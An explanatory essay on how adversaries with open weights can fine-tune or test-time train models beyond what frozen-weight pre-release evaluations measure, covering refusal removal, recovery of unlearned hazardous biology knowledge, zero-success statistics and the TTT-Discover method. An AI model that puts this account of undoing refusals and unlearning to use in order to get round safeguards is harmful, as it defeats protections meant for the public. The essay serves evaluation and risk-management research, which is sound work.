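# Test-Time Training by Adversaries and the Evaluation of Open-Weight Models

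## What someone with the weights can do that a pre-release test does not

A large language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. The weights usually stay fixed once the model is in use. In test-time training, someone gives the model a particular problem, lets it make many attempts, and keeps adjusting the weights based on those attempts in the hope that a later one will work. Researchers use the technique to work on open mathematical problems and to speed up slow software. It matters for safety because developers decide whether to publish a model's weights partly by testing whether the model can do dangerous things, and they nearly always keep the weights fixed during those tests. An adversary, meaning a person or group who has the weights and wants to use them for serious harm, can continue training the model.

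### Open weights

The Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai define an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). People often loosely call such models "open source", but most of the developers do not release the training data or training code. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot all publish open-weight models, which compete with the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model for any purpose, including cyber attacks (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

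A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can filter what customers send and receive, watch for abuse, cut off an account or replace the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares that episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year and that had more than three million downloads a month. If someone finds a hazard in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI can stop distributing it and publish a better model, but existing copies will keep working, so a developer can't undo the release of a model's weights the way it can reverse a decision to keep them closed.

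### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a task, in this case a dangerous one. The evaluator takes one version of the model, writes a set of tasks, allows a certain number of attempts at each and counts the successes. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report released with that model, describes a typical example. OpenAI gave GPT-4o the relevant tools and tasks related to autonomous replication, such as loading another language model onto a rented cloud account. The model scored 0% over 100 trials, although it completed some of the intermediate steps.

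Developers rely on results like this one. Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the news outlet Transformer that companies implicitly treat low scores as grounds for calling a model safe. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* calls this "safety-through-incompetence". The reasoning holds if the model really cannot do the task, because then it cannot help anyone else do it.

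It is hard to conclude from a test that a model cannot do something, because its score depends on both the model and elicitation, the evaluator's effort to get its best performance through better prompts, better tools, more attempts or further training. On some tasks that require a model to act over many steps, METR found that changing the elicitation affected scores much more than changing the model version. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites that result and concludes that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

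In most pre-release elicitation, the evaluator changes the model's inputs but not the model itself. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a test can give only a lower bound on the worst that the model might do. The evaluator sees the worst output among the prompts tried, and there are far too many possible prompts to try them all. Someone with the weights can also change the model itself.

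### How further training changes a model

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, more specific body of material. In the simplest form, the trainer supplies examples of good answers, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to make those answers more likely, in rounds called steps.

Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, so people commonly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. A model's weights are arranged in large rectangular tables. LoRA freezes a table W and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The altered model then uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a "rank" of 32, B measures 4,096 by 32 and A measures 32 by 4,096, so together they hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. B and A form an adapter, which takes less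 memory to train than the full set of weights and little space to store.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples of good answers. The model makes a batch of attempts at a task, and a verifier, such as a program that runs the model's code and checks its output, scores each attempt on whether it worked or how close it came. The algorithm then makes the kinds of attempt that scored above the rest of the batch more likely and the others less likely, and the model tries again. Nobody involved has to know the solution, as long as they can recognise one, or progress towards one.

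Che and colleagues measured how much a test can miss by leaving the weights alone when a developer has tried to delete knowledge from a model. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are forms of training meant to erase chosen knowledge, here hazardous biology. The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. After the most successful unlearning method it answered 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt-based attack raised the score only to 28%, so an evaluator using only prompts would have reported that the knowledge was gone. The best attack on the model's internals, a category that includes fine-tuning, raised it to 66%. Sixteen or fewer steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo leading unlearning methods.

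This is strong evidence that tests on fixed weights can miss a capability the model still has, but much weaker evidence that training adds a capability it never had. The attacks on the internals recovered what the model had once known and added little else. On the original model, which had not unlearned anything, they raised the score only from 70% to 71%.

### Removing refusals, training for a domain, training on the target

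Adversaries could fine-tune a model for quite different purposes, and much of the confusion on this subject comes from running them together.

The simplest thing someone with the weights can do is remove the model's refusals. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, but a modest amount of further training undoes this. The model then complies with those requests, though it is no more capable than before. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues note that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for users who could not have done it themselves.

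In broad adversarial fine-tuning, the adversary trains the model on many tasks from a dangerous field and hopes it also gets better at tasks in that field that were not in the training. OpenAI did this to its own gpt-oss model in biology and cybersecurity and called it "malicious fine-tuning" (*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*).

An adversary with one specific problem can update the weights on attempts at that problem, so the training does not need to carry over to others. A harmless example comes from competitions to write the fastest version of a small program for GPUs, the chips that AI models run on. The verifier runs each entry, checks that its output is right, and times it. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained an adapter for gpt-oss-120b on one such program for around $500 and produced a version faster than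 the best human entry.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues aim "to solve this very problem rather than generalize to other problems", whereas an ordinary developer wants a model that does well on average, for many users, on questions nobody has seen yet. They remark that their trained model may score very badly on most of its attempts as long as one of them beats the record. It would not matter if the model also became worse at writing every other GPU program, because they wanted only the one fast program and could discard the model once they had it. An evaluator who measured that model on a general programming test might well see no improvement.

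The model being trained need not be the one that carries out the task. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), which covers the same GPU program among other problems, trained a small model to propose ideas and used a much larger frozen model, GLM-5.2, to carry them out.

### The argument

Put together, these facts suggest an argument about what a failed test is worth:

1. A pre-release capability evaluation holds the model's weights fixed.
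2. An adversary who has downloaded the weights can change them, and can train on the one target that matters to them.
3. Training on a target can take a model from no successes to at least one.
4. So a score of zero before release does not put a ceiling on what the weights make possible.

A zero on a pre-release test describes the model as released, but the person deciding on a release needs to know the most that a well-resourced user could get out of the weights, which Tse and colleagues call the "upper envelope." The difference between the two does not imply that any particular model is dangerous, or that most zeros are misleading. It matters less for a closed model, since outsiders cannot train it unless somebody steals the weights or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

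By definition, adversaries can change the weights of an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues observe that serving and fine-tuning the very largest models takes substantial computing and expertise, which limits that work to well-resourced groups. An evaluation ends at release, but methods keep improving, and adversaries can use the newer ones. For example, OpenAI published its worst-case tests of gpt-oss in August 2025, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues published their method, using the larger gpt-oss model, five months later.

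The claim that training can lift success from zero needs stronger evidence than the GPU program provides. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used only problems with a continuous reward. A slow but correct program earns a little and a faster one earns more, so training can improve the model as soon as it can write any correct version. Many targets don't offer this kind of graded reward. If every attempt in a batch earns zero, no attempt scores better than the others, and plain reinforcement learning has no signal to learn from.

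Even with a usable signal, training does not always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports code-generation experiments in which the gains peaked after one or two steps and then shrank. At the lowest of three learning rates, the trained model never overtook the untrained one. The runs were small, with 320 attempts compared with the 25,600 that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used, and the paper's explanation is that its tasks gave so much feedback that there was soon nothing left to learn. Still, the result counts against assuming that more training means more success. Premise 3 is only that training *can* do this. Experiments have to establish which targets it works for, and with what kind of verifier.

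### Whether evaluators fine-tune yet

Evaluations currently hold the weights fixed, a practice that people in the field have complained about for years. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested early versions of the model and found them ineffective at replicating autonomously. ARC could not fine-tune the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* acknowledges that task-specific fine-tuning "could lead to a difference in performance" and that ARC would need to do its own fine-tuning to reach a reliable judgement.

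About two years later, Steven Adler, who once led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI according to Lawfare's *Steven Adler* page, reviewed what the leading companies had published. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler concluded that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions specially trained for a dangerous task, and that there was limited evidence it had followed through. A commenter named Daniel recalled telling colleagues in 2022 that dangerous-capability testing would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it. The colleagues agreed and said they would get to it eventually.

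By late 2026, developers had only partly adopted adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests. Che and colleagues had earlier noted that Meta reported none for Llama 2 or Llama 3. Expectations have risen faster than practice has changed. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues, who include a major open-weight developer, called worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step" that developers should take before an open release. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that the document published with each model state whether testing confirmed that fine-tuning gets past the safeguards, and how much effort that takes.

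Under a new policy dated 3 December 2026, DeepSeek will retest every candidate for open release without the safety filters that surround its hosted service, because those filters are not included in a download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) calls this the centrepiece of the policy, and Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the same account for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Neither article mentions fine-tuning. The new test is stricter, but removing an external filter does not change the weights. The model keeps the refusals and abilities it had after its developer trained it, so premise 1 applies to the new test as much as to the old ones.

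In the gpt-oss tests, whose method METR (2025) reviewed externally, OpenAI tried to make the model as capable as possible across two fields. Even these tests did not measure how well the model could do on a single target if an adversary put all their effort into training it on that target.

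## What a score of zero shows

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so it may fail a task on one attempt and succeed on another. Each attempt therefore has some probability p of success. When GPT-4o failed all 100 of its trials at autonomous replication, OpenAI learned that p was probably low, but not whether it was zero or one in a thousand. The difference matters to anyone who can make thousands of attempts, even if they never change the weights.

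### Success over many attempts

The usual measure of success over repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used this measure to test Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 short problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. On one of the paper's example problems, a single attempt had a 0.5% chance of working. At that rate, 100 attempts would all fail 61% of the time.

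Nobody knows p in advance, so the evaluator makes n attempts, counts c successes and estimates

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k recorded attempts that contain no success. It is tempting to put the observed rate c/n into the first formula instead, but Chen and colleagues show that this is biased, and the answer comes out too low on average. With 2 successes in 200 attempts, the shortcut gives a pass@100 of 63% and the proper estimator gives 75%.

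The estimator works only when k is no larger than n. When c is 0, it returns 0 for every such k, whether the evaluator made five attempts or five thousand. An evaluator who observes no successes still needs to know how high p could be.

### The upper bound after no successes

Doctors have the same problem when a new treatment has harmed none of the first few patients. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the answer for small clinical trials. If the true rate is p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

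(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this approximation to surgeons for n above 30.

Zero successes in 100 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%. If the true rate is only 0.1%, the evaluator will see 0 successes in 100 attempts about 90% of the time, but an adversary who makes 3,000 attempts will succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

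Putting the bound into the formula for pass@k gives the highest pass@k that the failures leave open, 1 − 0.05^(k/n).

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on p | Upper bound on pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3.0% |

A hundred failures can't rule out a 95% chance of success in the next hundred attempts. To lower the upper bound on pass@k to 5%, an evaluator needs about 58 times k failures and no successes. For an adversary who can make 1,000 attempts, that is about 58,000 failures. Published tests have used far fewer attempts. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, list the number of attempts per task in earlier cybersecurity evaluations, which ranges from 3 in the Cybench benchmark to 30 in Anthropic's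 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate of the rate. It is the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well, and the likely rate may be far lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that treating a 95% bound as a cautious estimate can backfire when it is used in a later calculation or decision. They prefer to combine the zero with everything else known about the case. For an AI model, that could include how far the failed attempts got and how similar models did.

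The bound also assumes independent attempts under fixed conditions. An adversary who rewrites the prompt, learns from the failures or trains the model changes p, so the earlier failures no longer bound it. However, repeated attempts are of little use against a target that locks the attacker out after the first one.

Evaluators can get a much tighter bound on the success rate by splitting a task into milestones. Phuong and colleagues did this in 2024 with two Gemini 1.0 models, starting the agent ten times from a prepared state at each of four milestones. Every run failed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reports that they put the chance of completing the whole task below 1 in 2,700, although ten failures at a single task are consistent with a success rate as high as 26%. The small number comes from multiplying four uncertain rates. It depends on the prepared states resembling the ones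 the agent would reach by itself, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites separate work in which milestone estimates were lower than the success rate on whole tasks.

### Why averages hide the rate on one task

Evaluators usually report one score for a whole set of tasks. If 100 failed attempts consist of five attempts at each of 20 tasks, the 3% bound applies to the average success rate across the 20. Five failures on a single task are still consistent with a 45% success rate on that task. A model that succeeds 45% of the time on one task and never on the other 19 has an average rate of about 2%, which is within the bound, but an adversary may care only about that one task.

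The same problem affects scores above zero. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. For most models and tasks, the share of problems solved rose smoothly with the number of attempts, and a power law described the logarithm of that share fairly well.

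That smooth curve is puzzling, because on any one problem the chance that every attempt fails should shrink exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found the exponential pattern on each individual problem. The average failure rate falls more slowly because a tail of problems have tiny success rates. The model solves the easy problems almost at once, then solves some of the harder ones with each large increase in attempts. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the mix of difficulties in the test, so an evaluator can't use it to work out the success rate for a particular target.

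More attempts also help only someone who can recognise a success. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave at least one right answer to 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems in 100 attempts, and to 98.44% in 10,000. When they had to pick one answer without an answer key, using a majority vote or a model trained to score answers, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

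### Predicting rare successes from small samples

Running 58,000 attempts at every task is expensive, so researchers have tried to forecast success at large k from small samples. The simplest way is to fit a straight line to the results on logarithmic scales and extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) found that this method sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%. An estimator based on Schaeffer and colleagues' work did better but consistently underestimated pass rates at large k.

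Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success rates across the tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They choose the curve that makes the observed successes and failures most likely, and make most of their attempts on the hardest tasks, because those tasks determine the results at large k. On programming, mathematics and jailbreaking data, their forecasts were the closest to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem.

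This forecast is useful for a set of tasks with some successes. If every task scored zero, the best-fitting curve is a rate of zero everywhere, so the forecast is zero too. Kazdan and colleagues also could not check rates below 1 in 10,000. They forecast the average over a test, which is not what an adversary with one target needs to know.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to forecast whether any of a very large number of prompts would get a harmful answer from a model when a small number had produced none. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they could calculate the chance of a specified answer without waiting for it to appear. They took the ten prompts with the highest chances, fitted a line to show how the highest chance grows with the number of prompts, and extended it. When they used 900 prompts to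 forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

An estimate within a factor of ten is imprecise, but it is much more informative than a score of zero. The version of the method that takes less compute needs a specified answer, so it doesn't suit a long task that a model could complete in thousands of ways. Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic version, which samples each prompt at least 100 times and takes much more compute. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates such small probabilities another way, by sampling variations in the model's internal activity. Jones and colleagues forecast at most a thousand times beyond their sample and assumed that later prompts would resemble the tested ones, though they note that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the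 model.

### Four causes of a zero

These calculations don't show why the model failed, which matters a lot once someone starts training it. METR's (2024) guidelines for eliciting capabilities separate "spurious" failures, which have an easy fix and little to do with ability, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. When an adversary has the weights, it helps to divide zeros further into refusals, failures of format or tools, success too rare to appear in the test, and missing skill.

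Refusals are the easiest to spot because they usually appear in the transcript. METR also counts milder versions, such as when a model wrongly believes it cannot use the internet, or does part of a task and suggests that someone else finish it. Agents also give up too early. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), agents sometimes went on to achieve things they had already judged impossible. Fine-tuning removes refusals easily, so the evaluator should remove them and rerun the test to see whether the model still fails for another reason.

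Failures of format or tools can look like incompetence. A model may work out the right answer but write it in a form that the scoring program rejects, or a bug may cut off its instructions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes agents that explore a database until they run out of steps, without sending the query that would answer the question. Such failures can also look like safety. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), an evaluation of phone-operating agents, reports that when the agents' screenshots were removed, unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but the share of cases in which the agents did nothing useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

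METR suggests that spurious failures should recur in much the same form, and that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to notice and correct them. A low score on easy tasks is another sign that the problem lies in the set-up. The evaluator can fix the fault and run the task again, and a little training on the format often corrects it too.

Some failures, such as overusing one tool, are easy to fix for one task, but the fix would cause problems on others. METR calls these "tradeoffs" and lets evaluators count them as real failures after a reasonable effort to fix them. That makes sense for measuring general ability, but an adversary with a single target needs the fix to work only on that target.

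If success is merely rare, the attempts tend to fail in different places, and the model completes each step in at least one attempt. More attempts will eventually produce a success. Training can also help a lot, provided that some attempt earns a reward.

A missing skill is harder to establish. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models, an older open-weight family, on the competition programming problems, and none solved any of them in 10,000 attempts per problem. They suspect that Pythia's training included too little code. That is plausible, but 10,000 failures at a problem are also consistent with a success rate of 0.03%, and no number of failures can distinguish a missing skill from a sufficiently rare success. The attempts themselves provide better evidence. If the model always fails at the same step, even when the evaluator supplies all the earlier steps and explains the tools,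 it probably can't do that step. A pass-or-fail reward on the target won't teach it, so the adversary would have to train the skill some other way.

These categories are a working guide. METR describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not confirmed by experiment that its types of failure behave as expected. A single zero can also have several causes at once.

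### Training to separate unfamiliarity from inability

An evaluator can also train the model briefly and see whether the failure goes away. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) do this to find out how much of a low score comes from a model's unfamiliarity with the test.

Their method has two stages, both using reinforcement learning. In the first, the model trains on one question with a known answer, mainly to learn what kind of response the test requires. In the second, it trains on the test questions without the answers. It answers each question 32 times, and the algorithm rewards the responses that agree with the most common answer. That answer is sometimes wrong, but if the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one, training reinforces the correct answer.

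Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model, and to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. In the originally reported scores, the fine-tuned versions beat the base model by an average of 27 percentage points. The gap almost disappeared after every model went through the two stages. One exception was a version trained on outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. That version kept an advantage and had apparently learned something the base model lacked.

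The scores closest to zero come from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with a reported 0.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and 0.1% on the harder OlympiadBench. After the two stages it scored 40.52% and 9.59%. But Wang and Heckel took the starting scores from other researchers' papers, so differences in how the two groups ran the tests may account for part of the increase. A fine-tuned version of the same model fell from a reported 50.0% to 46.27% on MATH500, which suggests that the test conditions differed slightly.

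In another test, the model reads a patient's medical records and chooses among four diagnoses. Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, rose from 21.9%, worse than guessing, to 42.3%. Two Qwen3 models reached about the level of human doctors. The first stage, which used four solved cases here, was essential for at least one model. Without it, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because unanimous answers earn the full reward whether or not they are right.

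The evidence supports Wang and Heckel's view that the models mostly had the ability before training, although some of the gain could be new skill from practice. One solved question can hardly teach a model mathematics, and majority voting mostly strengthens answers that the model already tends to give. Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models had not just memorised answers. For an evaluator worried about misuse, it matters less whether training uncovered the ability or created it, since an adversary can use it either way.

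The procedure is fast enough to be practical. For a very small model on a test of school mathematics, the whole evaluation took 126 minutes with the training and 19 without it. But Wang and Heckel say that majority voting does not suit programming, where agreement between answers is a poor guide to correctness, and they have not tried the method on agents that act over many steps. Many dangerous-capability tests involve programming, such agents, or both.

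## How a model is trained on a single problem

On many programming tasks, a trainer doesn't need a majority vote because a computer can run each attempt and measure how good it is. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built Test-Time Training to Discover (TTT-Discover), published in January 2026, around that kind of measurement. Several later papers extend the method or try to outperform it.

### The training loop

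TTT-Discover needs a written description of the problem and a program that scores solutions. One of its problems is TriMul, the GPU program on which the trained model beat the best human entry. TriMul performs one step of AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures. The reward is inversely proportional to the runtime, and code that gives wrong answers or takes too long earns zero.

Training repeats this cycle 50 times:

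1. The algorithm picks eight solutions from an archive of earlier ones. At the start the archive holds very little, such as random constructions for a mathematics problem.
2. The model reads the problem description and one of these solutions, reasons in text, and writes code for a new solution. It makes 64 attempts from each of the eight starting points, or 512 in total.
3. The scoring program gives each attempt a reward.
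4. The algorithm adds the best two new solutions from each starting point to the archive, which keeps at most about 1,000.
5. The algorithm updates the adapter once, so that the kinds of attempt with the highest rewards become more likely.

The algorithm compares each attempt only with the other 63 from the same starting point, so it doesn't reward an attempt for speed inherited from an already fast program. At the end, the user keeps the best solution from any of the cycles.

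### Rewarding the best attempt instead of the average

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the weights θ that maximise the expected reward,

J(θ) = E[R(a)]

where R(a) is the reward for an attempt a, and E is the average over the attempts that a model with weights θ would make. For someone who needs only one success, a high average is the wrong goal. Suppose one model scores 1 on every attempt, and another scores 10 on 1% of its attempts and 0 on the rest. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.1. But 512 attempts by the second model will include at least one score of 10 about 99% of the time.

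Yuksekgonul and colleagues replace the average with what they call an entropic objective. For a given starting point, it is

J_β(θ) = log E[e^(βR(a))]

The exponential gives high rewards far more weight than moderate ones, and β sets how much more. When β is close to zero, the objective ranks models almost the same way as the ordinary average. As β grows, the objective depends more on the best attempt. With β = 1, the reliable model in the example gets a value of 1 and the erratic one about 5.4, so training would now favour the erratic one.

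In the weight update, each attempt counts in proportion to

A(a) = e^(βR(a)) / E[e^(βR)] − 1

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If four attempts score 0, 0, 1 and 2, ordinary reinforcement learning compares them with their mean of 0.75 and makes the last two more likely. With β = 2, the four values of A are about −0.94, −0.94, −0.54 and +2.41, so only the best attempt becomes more likely, even though the third also scored above the mean. The full method also subtracts a small penalty when the model drifts too far from its original behaviour.

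No single β works well throughout training. A large β early on lets a few lucky attempts dominate the updates, which makes training unstable, while a small β later, when improvements are tiny, gives all the attempts nearly equal weight. The algorithm therefore sets β separately for each group of 64 attempts. It raises β until the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weights from an equal split reaches ln 2, which is as concentrated as dividing all the weight equally among half of the attempts. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant doesn't change the weights, so an improvement in the fifth decimal place can affect training as strongly as a halved runtime.

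### Choosing which solution to build on

In most of these experiments, each attempt is limited to about 26,000 tokens (word fragments), including both the prompt and the model's reasoning. By starting from earlier solutions, the model can build on improvements over many attempts. But if it always starts from the current best solution, it may keep refining one idea and never find a better one.

The algorithm balances these with a rule called PUCT, adapted from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. It gives each archived solution s a score,

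score(s) = Q(s) + c · D · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

and builds on the solutions with the highest scores. Q(s) is the best reward among the new solutions that started from s, or the reward of s itself if the algorithm has not used it yet. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive. D is the gap between the best and worst rewards there, T is the number of times the algorithm has built on any solution, and n(s) is the number of times it has built on s or its descendants. The constant c, which is 1 here, sets how much the second term matters. That term shrinks as a solution gets used, so neglected ones eventually get a turn.

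AlphaZero uses the average result for Q, whereas TTT-Discover uses the best result because only the best solution matters. TTT-Discover also avoids choosing a solution and any of its ancestors or descendants in the same cycle, which keeps the eight starting points varied.

### Set-up, cost and results

Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept nearly all settings the same for every problem. They trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter for gpt-oss-120b over 50 steps of 512 attempts, or 25,600 attempts in total. A run cost about $500, or two cents an attempt, which many individuals could afford. They used Tinker, a hosted training service from Thinking Machines. A hosted service can refuse customers, but the method doesn't require one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) used the same objective to train all the weights of the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 16 H200 GPUs.

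The researchers report results for every problem they tried, not only their successes. As a baseline, they had the untrained model make 25,600 independent attempts at each problem. On some problems, they also ran OpenEvolve with the same number of attempts. OpenEvolve is an evolutionary search program that repeatedly shows a frozen model its earlier programs and prompts it to write better ones.

| Problem | Best human result | Frozen model, 25,600 attempts | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
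|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on H100, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | – | 1,161 |
| TriMul on A100 (lower) | 4,532 | 9,220 | – | 2,198 |
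| TriMul on B200 (lower) | 1,039 | 3,255 | – | 914 |
| TriMul on MI300X (lower) | 2,516 | 4,902 | – | 1,556 |
| MLA-Decode, first of three machines (lower) | 1,654 | 2,286 | – | 1,669 |
| AtCoder contest 39 (higher) | 566,997 | 554,171 | – | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest 58 (higher) | 847,674,723 | 772,429,752 | – | 848,414,228 |
| Denoising, blood cells (higher) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Denoising, lung cells (higher) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

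In the mathematics problems, the model must find a function that proves a tighter bound on some constant. In the minimum overlap problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955, one splits the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal sets and counts, for each k, the pairs that differ by k. The goal is to find how small the largest count can be as a fraction of n. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches with frozen Gemini models, had lowered the upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924. TTT-Discover then lowered it by 16 times as much. The frozen gpt-oss-120b could also beat AlphaEvolve's bound through repeated attempts, and training improved the result further.

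TTT-Discover also set a record on the first autocorrelation inequality, but it fell short of AlphaEvolve's 0.9610 on the second. For packing circles into a square, it trained the smaller Qwen3-8B and matched the best known results.

The gap between the trained and frozen models was widest in GPU programming. In the TriMul competition, the trained model's code beat the top human entries on four types of GPU, although it was timed on only one of them during training. In MLA-Decode, a second GPU competition, its code roughly tied with the top human entries and did not beat any of them by a statistically significant margin.

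AtCoder runs programming contests on problems such as planning and routing. TTT-Discover's programs would have won both contests it was tested on. In contest 39, it started from another AI system's program, which would have placed fifth. In contest 58, it started without an existing program, and the frozen model's best program scored well below the fifth-placed human's.

The denoising task is to remove measurement errors from data on gene activity in single cells. TTT-Discover began with MAGIC, the leading existing method. OpenEvolve scored nearly as well, even though its prompts grew so long that the model often had too little room to finish an answer. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the result, warned that a better score on such a test may not bring better biological insight.

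### How much the training itself contributes

Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on TriMul to see which ones mattered, keeping the number of attempts the same. They timed these runs on their own H100 set-up, so the numbers differ slightly from the competition results.

| Training | Reuse of earlier solutions | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic objective, adaptive β | PUCT | 1,203 |
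| Entropic objective, fixed β | PUCT | 1,484 |
| Average reward | PUCT | 1,986 |
| None | PUCT | 2,061 |
| Entropic objective, adaptive β | Simpler rule, usually the best so far | 1,329 |
| Entropic objective, adaptive β | None | 5,274 |
| Average reward | None | 5,329 |
| None | None | 5,352 |

Reusing earlier work cut the runtime by about 61% without changing the weights, and adding training cut the remaining runtime by 42%. Training without reuse achieved almost nothing. The comparison between TTT-Discover and 25,600 independent attempts therefore overstates the effect of training, because much of the difference comes from reuse.

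The model beat the best human entry, which took 1,371 microseconds, only when it was trained with the entropic objective and an adaptive β. With no training, its best program took 2,061 microseconds. Ordinary reinforcement learning with reuse reduced that only to 1,986, so an evaluator who used it might have concluded that training hardly helps. The table gives the best program from each configuration, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might improve the weaker ones.

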